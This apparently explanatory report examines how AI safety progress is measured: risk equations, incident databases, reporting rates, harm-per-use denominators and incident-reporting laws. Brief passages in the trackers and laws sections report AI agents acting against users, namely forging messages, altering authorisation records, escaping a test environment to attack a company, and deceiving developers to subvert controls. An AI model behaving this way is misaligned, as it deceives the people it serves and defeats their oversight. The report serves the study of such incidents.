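# Measuring progress on AI safety: incidents, capability thresholds, exposure and vulnerability

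## Safety progress and the components of risk

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some harms are already familiar, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, a biased model treating one group of people worse than another, or a death that leads a family to sue. Others have not happened, such as a disaster in which people lose control of an advanced system. Developers, regulators and insurers want to know whether the danger is growing or shrinking, so they need indicators, which are quantities they can observe repeatedly and compare over time. The main candidates are counts of incidents (events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did), capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator has said it wants stronger safeguards), and measures of exposure (how much AI systems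 can reach) and vulnerability (how easily damage follows when they fail).

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes its definition of safety from system safety engineering, where a safe system is one that does not damage people, the natural environment or property. The paper separates safety from alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values, because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt somebody else. Its example is a self-driving car. Getting into the correct lane before a turn is a functional requirement. Not crossing a lane boundary when that would force another driver to brake, accelerate or corner too sharply is a safety requirement, and a car could get better at choosing lanes without getting better at meeting it.

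### Three meanings of progress

People who say AI is becoming safer may mean that it does less harm, that it poses less risk of future harm, or that protection is keeping up with its capabilities.

Less harm is a claim about the record: fewer people hurt this year than last, or the same number hurt less badly. Risk is a claim about the future. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recounts. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) quotes, is almost identical. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, turn the idea into a number. Write ω for a possible outcome, p(ω) for its probability and L(ω) for the loss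 it would bring. The risk R is then

R = Σ p(ω) × L(ω),

the average loss to expect over a chosen period. They concede that their model observes neither the probabilities nor the losses directly, and has to work from the system's behaviour.

When danger builds up unnoticed, risk can rise even though no harm occurs. *The Disaster Risk, Global Change, and Sustainability Nexus* (Peduzzi, 2019) compares disaster risk to a house of cards, which is built slowly but collapses after a single shock. For example, if a town spreads over a flood plain during twenty dry years, its flood risk rises even though it has had no flood damage.

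Protection keeps up with capability when safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or limit harm) improve at least as fast as AI systems' dangerous capabilities grow. Protection can therefore fall behind even while safeguards improve. For example, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI companies track both how quickly AI is automating safety research and how quickly it is automating capabilities research.

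A year can look good by one of these meanings and bad by another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight), describes roughly this situation. Successive generations of models have made sustained gains on published benchmarks of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Reliability, meaning consistency, robustness and predictability, has improved more slowly than capability. The worst cases appear to be getting worse, from cases about refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. This claim about severity is a plausible reading rather than a measured trend, because it rests on a few conspicuous cases and the lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business.

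Confusing the meanings leads to bad inferences. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a rise in recorded incidents from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025 and takes it as a sign that deployment is growing faster than assurance. That may well be true, but a count of past harm cannot establish it alone, because recorded incidents would also rise if people used AI far more, or reported its failures more diligently, while protection stayed the same.

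### The risk equation

The standard way to divide risk into components comes from the study of earthquakes, floods and storms. In July 1979 the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought specialists in these fields to Geneva, partly to agree on common terms, because different disciplines were using "risk" for different quantities. UNDRO published the result as *Natural disasters and vulnerability analysis* (1980).

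UNDRO's expert group defined a natural hazard as the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon occurs in a given area within a given period. It defined vulnerability as the resulting degree of loss, from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss), and "elements at risk" as the people, buildings, services and economic activity in the area. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. Suppose a flood has a 1 in 50 chance of striking in any year, reaches 1,000 houses and destroys 30% of their value. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 6 houses' worth of damage a year. Real floods vary in size, so an annex replaces the first two numbers with an integral over all magnitudes x, ∫ d(x) p(x) dx, where p(x) is the probability density of a flood of that magnitude and d(x) is the share of value it destroys.

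This changed what counted as a cause. Until the 1970s, as Peduzzi recounts, research on disasters concentrated on the hazard, and the new definition put decisions about where and how to build on an equal footing with the weather. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, now gives the equation in its familiar form, with "exposure" in the place of the elements at risk:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

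Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply an equation of the same form to AI safety but call it "notional". In their version, "hazard" covers severity and prevalence, and the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". An analyst adding several hazards together then weights each by its probability. They give the example of a car crash, where a driver can reduce the risk by slowing down (less hazard), taking less dangerous roads (less exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (less vulnerability).

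The hazard from an AI system is the source of possible harm, which consists of the system's capability (what it can do) and its propensity (what it tends to do). Exposure is the number and kind of contacts between the system and what it could harm. Vulnerability is how likely and how severe the harm is once the hazard meets an exposed system or person. For an agent that manages a company's databases, the hazard is its ability to delete records and its tendency to do so without being asked, the exposure is the databases it has permission to change, and one vulnerability is the lack of a recent backup.

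In Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme, alignment research makes hazards rarer and milder, monitoring reduces exposure to them, and robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Systemic safety, their term for work such as improving defences against malicious uses of AI, can reduce all three.

A hypothetical example shows how the factors combine. A chatbot gives one harmful output per 10,000 uses, people use it 50 million times a year, and 1 in 100 harmful outputs leads to harm. The next year, the developer halves the rate of harmful outputs, but use triples.

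| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: harmful outputs per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Exposure: uses | 50 million | 150 million |
| Vulnerability: harms per harmful output | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Harmful outputs | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Expected harms | 50 | 75 |
| Expected harms per million uses | 1 | 0.5 |

The developer has made a real improvement by halving the risk per conversation, but the number of people harmed has still risen from 50 to 75. The risk per conversation, in the last row, matters to a parent deciding whether a child may use the chatbot, while a health ministry should care about the total in the row above. The total would have stayed at 50 if the share of harmful outputs that end in harm had fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150, perhaps because users checked the answers more often. The figures also give every harm equal weight, so if the newer model is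 more capable and its failures do more damage, the rise from 50 to 75 understates the change.

Engineers often measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so the first-year chatbot, which was right 99.99% of the time, had four. Halving its error rate adds log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 of a nine, but tripling its use offsets a gain of log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48. The developer therefore needed nearly 4.5 nines to keep the number of errors from rising.

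Even in this simple case, 50 is only the expected number of harms. If the harms occur independently, the count in a given year will typically differ from 50 by about 7, so a fall from 52 to 46 would be no evidence that risk had fallen.

### Where the equation breaks down

The example held vulnerability fixed while hazard and exposure changed, which seldom happens in real systems. *Making a Riskier Future*, a report on disaster risk from the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery, notes that a change in one component can influence the others. With AI, a lower hazard could easily raise both exposure and vulnerability. A chatbot that errs less often may attract more users, and those users may check its answers less.

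Attackers make the problem worse because, unlike a flood, a burglar or a hacker with an AI tool looks for the weakest target. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Once intent is present, the hazard depends on the vulnerability, so the two can't be estimated separately and then multiplied.

There are also no agreed units. UNDRO's version was a true product, because multiplying a probability, a proportion and a number of houses gives a number of houses. "Capability" and "propensity" have no comparable units, and *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024), which applies the equation to human extinction, states that it is not mathematically valid. The list of factors varies too. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds a fourth, the response to the danger. Banerjee and Raju split risk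 into parts due to data, hardware and models, and add these instead of multiplying them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by likelihood, severity and how hard the hazard is to observe. A score of 40 is presumably worse than a score of 20, but there is no reason to think it means twice the harm, and no way to compare it with a 40 under another company's framework.

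Averages are a poor guide to irreversible losses. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the risk equation by dividing by the ability to cope. They argue that this ability might be zero if people lost control of a very powerful AI system, in which case the risk would have no upper limit. The algebra is crude, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a society can learn only from harms it can recover from.

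So the equation works best as a reliable checklist of what else must have stayed the same for a better number to mean less danger. It will not give a trustworthy estimate of total AI risk.

### Lagging and leading indicators

Each candidate indicator measures a different part of risk. An incident record reflects the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but only after the fact and only for reported events. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that incident databases cannot measure risk without further data on how widespread the systems are and how often people report their failures. Dividing harm by use removes the volume of exposure but leaves hazard and vulnerability mixed together. A capability threshold tracks what a model can do, which is part of the hazard, but not what it tends to do.

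Exposure and vulnerability can be measured before anyone is harmed. An auditor can list the systems an agent has permission to change, or test whether the backups work. Where no such test exists, researchers can at least ask experts for their opinions, though these fall short of measurement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected ratings from 272 experts, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how vulnerable various actors and economic sectors are to each of 24 AI risks.

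Lagging indicators, such as road deaths, change after harm has occurred, while leading indicators, such as worn brakes, change before it. Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, fall in between because something has already gone wrong but there is still time to act. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should treat near misses as data on the health of a deployment, not as isolated anecdotes from users.

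Insurance shows why the distinction matters for AI. Insurers normally base prices on past losses. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for AI agents because the length of tasks agents complete on their own is doubling about every four months, so any model built on past claims will describe systems customers no longer use. They propose basing prices partly on tests of how an agent performs now, much as cyber insurers can draw on staged break-ins. Khlaaf gives a different reason for looking ahead. Risk assessors in safety engineering start from hazards instead of accidents because the link between individual failures and accidents is not obvious and may be hard to establish.

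However, nearly all leading indicators are proxies, measured in place of something that nobody can observe directly. Worn brakes are a good proxy for crashes because engineers understand brakes and can check against decades of crash records. For many AI proxies, such records are short or missing, and for catastrophes, one hopes they will never exist. Lagging data would show whether a leading indicator gave good warning, but they arrive too late to prevent the harm.

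### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator deserves attention to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure, changes early enough to act on, is hard to game and would change someone's decision.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks intended to test the safety of AI systems and found technical, epistemic and sociotechnical shortcomings. Their proposed remedies include better probabilistic metrics and the use of measurement theory to connect what a benchmark is meant to test with the real world. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test set may still comply with the same request if it is worded differently or is one step of a long task.

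How early a measurement is needed depends on how long the response takes. At the doubling time that Trout and colleagues cite, the tasks an agent can do grow eightfold in a year. An annual survey could therefore be accurate but describe systems that its readers have already replaced, although an annual survey might work well for building codes.

People may game a safety measure as soon as anything depends on it. A company can lower its incident count by making its product safer or by making complaints harder to file. *The Watchtower Imperative* describes the published counts as severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent and partly because the law requires reports only above a high threshold. It helps to ask who produces a figure, who gains when it improves, and whether an outsider could repeat the measurement.

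The last test is whether an indicator could change a decision; if it could not, it is of academic interest only. UNDRO's experts had this use in mind from the start. They wanted estimates of risk so that planners could compare alternative sites for a settlement and decide how much risk was locally acceptable. An indicator can be useful even when the cause of a change in it is unclear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a threshold on the speed of AI progress, intended to detect when AI begins to accelerate its own development. A jump in speed might instead come from extra computing power, and the measure alone would not show which had happened. The paper argues that crossing the threshold could still warrant a response, since faster progress raises the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons whatever its cause. On that argument, a jump can be a good reason to strengthen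 safeguards even if it is weak evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

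## Incident counts

The number of recorded incidents is the simplest candidate indicator and the one journalists quote most. Many of the published figures come from three trackers: the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries; and the Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They use different sources and record different kinds of event, so nobody can add their totals or use one to check another.

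### What each tracker collects

The AI Incident Database grew out of work that Sean McGregor began in 2018. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that aviation and nuclear power kept systematic records of their failures, while AI companies did not and so repeated one another's mistakes. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it qualifies. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". This definition includes allegations and near misses, but only if they concern a particular event.

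That last condition excludes many reports, and McGregor and colleagues give examples. One was about a Chinese "AI prosecutor" that had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) endanger online relationships but gave no specific case. A third described research in which small changes to street signs fooled image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. The database lists such reports separately as "issues", meaning alleged harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

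Because some systems fail in the same way thousands of times, the editors also class a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, involves the same systems and does similar harm. This keeps the list manageable, but it means an incident has no standard size. Two entries on the AI Incident Database's home page in mid-November 2026 each counted as one incident. In one, an autonomous bus in Japan hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. In the other, a Taiwanese gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of about US$28 million.

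Unlike the database, which relies on editors, the OECD's monitor uses software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label becomes the event's label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and merges it with any that match. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news for months may be counted several times.

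The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it involves actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss is therefore a hazard in the OECD's monitor but an incident in the AI Incident Database. In the risk equation, "hazard" means a source of harm rather than an event.

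These definitions are broad, and the models apply them loosely. When Barclays cut its workforce by 5% after AI had made some of its work more efficient, the OECD monitor recorded an incident, on the grounds that job losses harm communities. The monitor also classified a general warning about criminals using AI against financial firms as a hazard, even though the article described no specific attack. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably have filed that warning as an issue.

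The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, looks only for cases outside the laboratory in which an AI system acted against its user's intentions. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item, lists examples such as forging messages from the user, altering records of what the user had authorised, and imitating the user's writing style to issue dangerous instructions. Most of the cases did no serious harm. According to Eastern Eye (2026), the project relies on people describing their experiences on X, and most of them are software developers using AI at work. A case can enter the record only if somebody notices it, thinks it important and posts about it.

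| | Main source of cases | What qualifies | Treatment of near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly from the press | A specific event in which someone alleges harm or near harm | Counted as incidents |
| OECD monitor | News articles, sorted by language models | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Counted as hazards |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | An AI system acting against its user's intentions | Counted with the other cases |

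The trackers do not agree on what counts as one incident. The Observatory found over 300 cases in July 2026. In August, the OECD's monitor recorded the news of that finding as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

### The latest figures

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Another tally of the same database gives 346 for 2025. A gap of this size is expected because the editors keep adding old events, so each year's total depends on when it is counted.

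The database numbers each incident, so its growth is easy to follow. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, lists the new numbers every three months. The first row below comes from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), and the next three come from later instalments. The last row is the highest number on the home page in mid-November minus the final number in the July roundup.

| Period | New incident numbers | Per month | Source |
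|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 | Atherton |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 | Atherton |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 | Atherton |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 | Atherton |
| August–mid-November 2026 | about 210 | 60 | AI Incident Database |

The database was growing nearly twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. But this rate measures how fast the editors added incidents, many of which were old. Between May and July 2026, they added 122 entries, numbered 1471 to 1592. Only 41 of those incidents are dated within those three months, and 47 are from 2025 or earlier, including a wrongful arrest in 2021 and an earthquake alert that failed in February 2023.

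Incident counts also depend on what interests the editors. At least 15 of the 148 entries in that batch come from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-generated videos around an election there led him to search the local press and then work backwards in time. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company. The same warning must apply to the total, since it is the sum of the clusters.

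Figures for the OECD's monitor are harder to establish. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put its growth at about 330 reports a month, apparently in 2025. The OECD's account of its method gives a similar rate in one place, around 10 incidents or hazards a day, but an average of 30 a day in another. Around mid-September 2026, the running total was about 17,629 in one OECD listing and about 17,048 in another. The OECD is reclassifying its older records, which may explain the difference.

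A stricter definition removes much of that total. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the monitor with the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, kept only events in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and combined records of the same episode. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the monitor. Only about a third of the monitor's entries therefore counted as separate harmful events that the other two collections did not already contain.

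The Observatory reported the steepest rise. DoNews puts its count at 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July, an increase of 94%, with a cumulative total of 1,664 by 9 August. *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*, in the Russian outlet The Insider, gives a higher number, 338, but for the thirty days from 9 July to 7 August.

June was a quiet month compared with those before it, which makes the jump to July look larger than it was. Subtracting June, July and roughly 100 cases for early August from the total leaves about 1,100 for the earlier months. If the Observatory began work in February 2026, as DoNews reports, those months averaged about 275 cases, and July was only about 11% higher. The Insider dates the start to November 2025 but counts cases from the beginning of 2026, which gives an average of about 220 for January to May and puts July about 39% higher. Increased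 reporting could also explain any rise in July. That month an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, and developers who had read about it may have been readier to post about their own agents' misbehaviour.

### What a count is made of

These difficulties all come from the same source. Let E be the number of times people use AI systems in a year (exposure), h the number of harmful events per use, and r the share of harmful events that reach the database (the reporting rate). The number of harmful events is E × h, so the recorded count C is

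C = E × h × r.

Abraham and colleagues list essentially the same three factors. Suppose that in one year people use a system 100 million times, it causes harm twice per million uses, and 10% of the harmful events are reported. The next year, use triples, harm per use halves, and the share of harmful events reported doubles.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (E) | 100 million uses | 300 million uses | × 3 |
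| Harm per use (h) | 2 per million | 1 per million | × ½ |
| Harmful events (E × h) | 200 | 300 | × 1½ |
| Reporting rate (r) | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents (C) | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

The count triples even though harmful events have risen by only 50% and each use has become half as dangerous. A newspaper could report the last row accurately and still leave readers believing the system had become three times as dangerous.

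Since E × h = C / r, we need only the count and the reporting rate to tell whether total harm has grown. The count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, so harmful events became more common unless the reporting rate also rose by at least 55%. To tell whether AI became more dangerous per use, we also need exposure, because h = C / (E × r). Assuming the reporting rate stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%.

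Estimating r is difficult because it depends on whether the victim realises that AI was involved, whether a journalist takes an interest, what language the article is in, and how much time an editor has. It also varies between kinds of harm. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents with self-driving cars were reported after an average of 170 days, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Slow reporting makes the most recent months look safer than they were.

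The volume of AI news measures journalists' interest in AI, so dividing incidents by it is a poor substitute for dividing by exposure. In a standing note on the monitor's home page, the OECD uses news volume to correct for press attention and reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But a wave of articles about share prices or new products would lower that share without making anybody safer.

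Abraham and colleagues try a more careful correction on 296 deepfake incidents. They estimate exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and public attention from Google searches for "deepfake". The raw count stays near zero through 2022 and surges in 2023, but the corrected series jumps in March 2022. If the correction is right, anyone watching the raw count would have noticed the change a year late. But popularity among programmers is a rough guide to how many deepfakes people make, so I would not put much weight on the exact date.

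The mix of incidents has also changed. An MIT analysis that sorted the AI Incident Database by type of harm found that systems for generating images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents. Between 2021 and 2025, the share involving fraud and manipulation rose, and the share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. The incidents reported in 2025 were therefore largely cases of people using working tools to deceive others. A developer that made its own products more reliable would have had little effect on the recent growth in incidents.

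Finally, the formula assumes that each entry records a different harmful event that really happened. False allegations, near misses and duplicates increase C but not the harm.

### A test against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where press-based incident counts can be compared with better data. State law requires every company testing these cars on public roads to report any collision within ten days and its total mileage every year, with penalties for failing to do so. These reports do not depend on whether journalists cover a collision.

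Abraham and colleagues, who include the founder of the AI Incident Database, compared the two records month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, so the monthly press count accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. To allow for the possibility that press reports arrived late, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at two months, was 0.199 and was not statistically significant.

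They then asked whether the two records would at least lead to the same broad judgement. They had defined six phases through which a type of incident may pass, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and they applied the same rules to each record separately. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible:

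κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. The collision reports also showed five abrupt shifts in the pattern, only two of which appeared in the press-based series. One of the missing shifts came in early 2020, when the pandemic probably disrupted testing.

The test has weaknesses. The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its stated dates are only 74 months apart. The press-based series also seems to include Tesla cars driving under human supervision and incidents in other states. Neither would appear in California's reports on autonomous vehicles, so some of the disagreement comes from comparing different sets of cars. And when a monthly count never exceeds 4, chance alone can hide a real relationship, so annual totals might well agree better. Still, the result rules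 out using the press count as a monthly gauge of collisions. Self-driving cars should be an easy case, since their crashes happen in public and reporters follow them closely, so there is little reason to expect a better match for harms that happen in private.

### What companies disclose

The organisations that build and run AI systems have the best view of their failures, but they seldom publish what they know. McGregor blames liability law, because a company that keeps a frank written record of how its product hurt people may have to hand it to the next plaintiff's lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as a record of harms without using the word "harm".

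US securities filings offer a way to see how much information reaches the public. Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and may face legal liability if they mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in AI incidents. They used language models to sort incidents and disclosed risks into the same 24 types, and checked samples against human coders' labels. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

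Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the general type of risk both before and after the incident in 44.5% of cases, and at neither time in 50%. Companies added the type of risk after the incident in only 5.2% of cases, so investors seldom learned anything new from the later filings. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, also found that companies rarely mention specific incidents in their filings.

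Companies' filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. For example, filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The legal test for disclosure is whether a reasonable investor would care, and harm to outsiders meets it only if it is likely to cost the company money.

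The shares depend on how finely one sorts the risks. With 7 broad categories in place of 24 types, 42% of incidents remain undisclosed, and if mentioning any AI harm counts as disclosure, 26% do. The figure of under 2% does not depend on the categories. It is a share of incidents that had already become public, nearly always because someone other than the company had spoken about them. Harms known only to the company are in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the figure is not the reporting rate r in the formula.

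### What reporting laws would add

A law could raise the share of incidents that get reported and, just as usefully, keep that share steady. California's collision rule does both because it covers any collision, sets a short deadline, and collects the mileage needed to calculate a collision rate. The newer laws on AI in general have few of these features.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Many reports are unlikely before then. As Allmendinger and colleagues point out, the reports will go to the authorities and not to the public. Outside researchers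 will therefore see a better count only if the authorities publish one. A separate code of practice covers incident reporting by developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines what this law and the EU's would miss. Both laws generally count an incident only after harm has occurred. In California, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) qualifies only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. A developer can detect the theft but may never learn what the thieves did next. SB 53 waives the need for confirmed harm only when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

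Thresholds create another gap. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a security breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both figures. Neither law provides for adding up small harms with a common cause. At its peak, xAI's Grok chatbot produced an estimated 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as a minor or moderate harm on its own, but the total harm was severe. European financial firms already have to combine computer failures with the same root cause and report them together.

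Some harms happen too gradually to report as single events. For example, a small share of a chatbot's users might become delusional over several months of conversation. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed an agreed limit. Developers would measure how common a harm is and report abnormal changes. This seems right to me for psychological harms, and it would also supply the denominator that event reports lack, but companies would first have to agree on what to measure.

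New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Because it also applies to frontier developers, it will probably produce reports from much the same few companies as California's law. Reports under either law are unlikely to include much information about the scams and fake images that are common in the AI Incident Database. The people responsible for these are often anonymous and use whatever tools are available.

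The US Congress is considering a wider approach in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would define terms from "hazard" to "catastrophe" and set out a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because companies and officials have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades and security reports provoke less resistance than a register of harms that might help plaintiffs.

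Any of these laws will distort the trend at first, because r jumps in the year a reporting duty begins and raises the count even if the technology has not changed. Comparisons make sense only from the second year onwards, and only while the rules stay the same. A duty to report also does not guarantee informative reports. Allmendinger and colleagues found that before the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies that warned investors about such risks were more likely to suffer a breach later. After the guidance, companies included the warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the link weakened.

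### What counts do well

Incident databases are still useful because a single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm can happen, whatever the reporting rate. Developers can dismiss a danger as speculation until there is such a case, after which the debate is about how common the harm is.

The reports behind the count also show how things go wrong. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 includes Waymo robotaxis that reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio, light-rail tracks in Phoenix and closed construction zones in Arizona and California. These events would hardly affect a collision rate, but an engineer reading them together would suspect a common weakness in recognising where a car should not go. Abraham and colleagues also found that reading incident reports had an advantage over counting them. They used their knowledge of the industry to identify three turning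 points for self-driving cars in California from the reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Because they already knew the history, this was easier than spotting a turning point as it happens.

A count can also set a lower bound. If a database contains 40 verified deaths, there were at least 40, and a regulator who would act on 10 doesn't need the exact total. This works only if the entries are verified, and the AI Incident Database accepts allegations, while the OECD does not check the articles its monitor collects. Allmendinger and colleagues drew on three collections, removed duplicates and required actual harm, so their count of 9,001 incidents comes closer to a true minimum. It still depends on the news reports being accurate and on a language model having read them correctly. On a sample of 100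 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (kappa = 0.92).

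## Harm per use

A regulator can learn from a verified count of 40 deaths that a product can kill, but not whether it is getting safer, because the number of people using it may have changed too. Measuring that requires a rate, which is the number of harmful events (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for them (the denominator). *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of denominators the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

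Hiring shows that knowing a technology is widely used does not help much in measuring harm per use. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, and over 90% of employers with such software let it do the initial screening. But employers don't have to disclose when AI helped to screen a candidate, and vendors don't publish how often their software is used. Nobody can therefore divide the documented cases of discrimination by the number of decisions.

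### Choosing the denominator

Even with perfect records, someone has to decide what counts as one opportunity for harm. Santoro considers three candidates for medicine. The first is the model output, which is any prediction, risk score or warning the software generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is the AI-assisted decision, in which a clinician responds to a recommendation. The third and broadest is the patient encounter, which is any visit or stay during which an AI system was active.

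The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. For example, a hospital's AI tools might be active in 10,000 patient stays a year. They generate 2 million outputs, clinicians respond to 40,000 recommendations, and 20 patients come to harm. The next year the vendor doubles the number of risk scores running in the background, nothing else about the workload changes, and 30 patients come to harm.

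| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Harms per million model outputs | 10 | 7.5 | −25% |
| Harms per 1,000 AI-assisted decisions | 0.5 | 0.75 | +50% |
| Harms per 1,000 patient encounters | 2 | 3 | +50% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a 25% improvement per output in a year when harm to patients rose by half.

Outputs are also the hardest of the three to use, since a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of them and computer systems can't trace which one contributed to an injury. Encounters are the easiest to count, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that settled the diagnosis. Decisions look like the best unit for medicine because they are where AI can change a patient's care. Most electronic health records do not yet mark which decisions involved AI, but Santoro thinks better logging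 could fix this.

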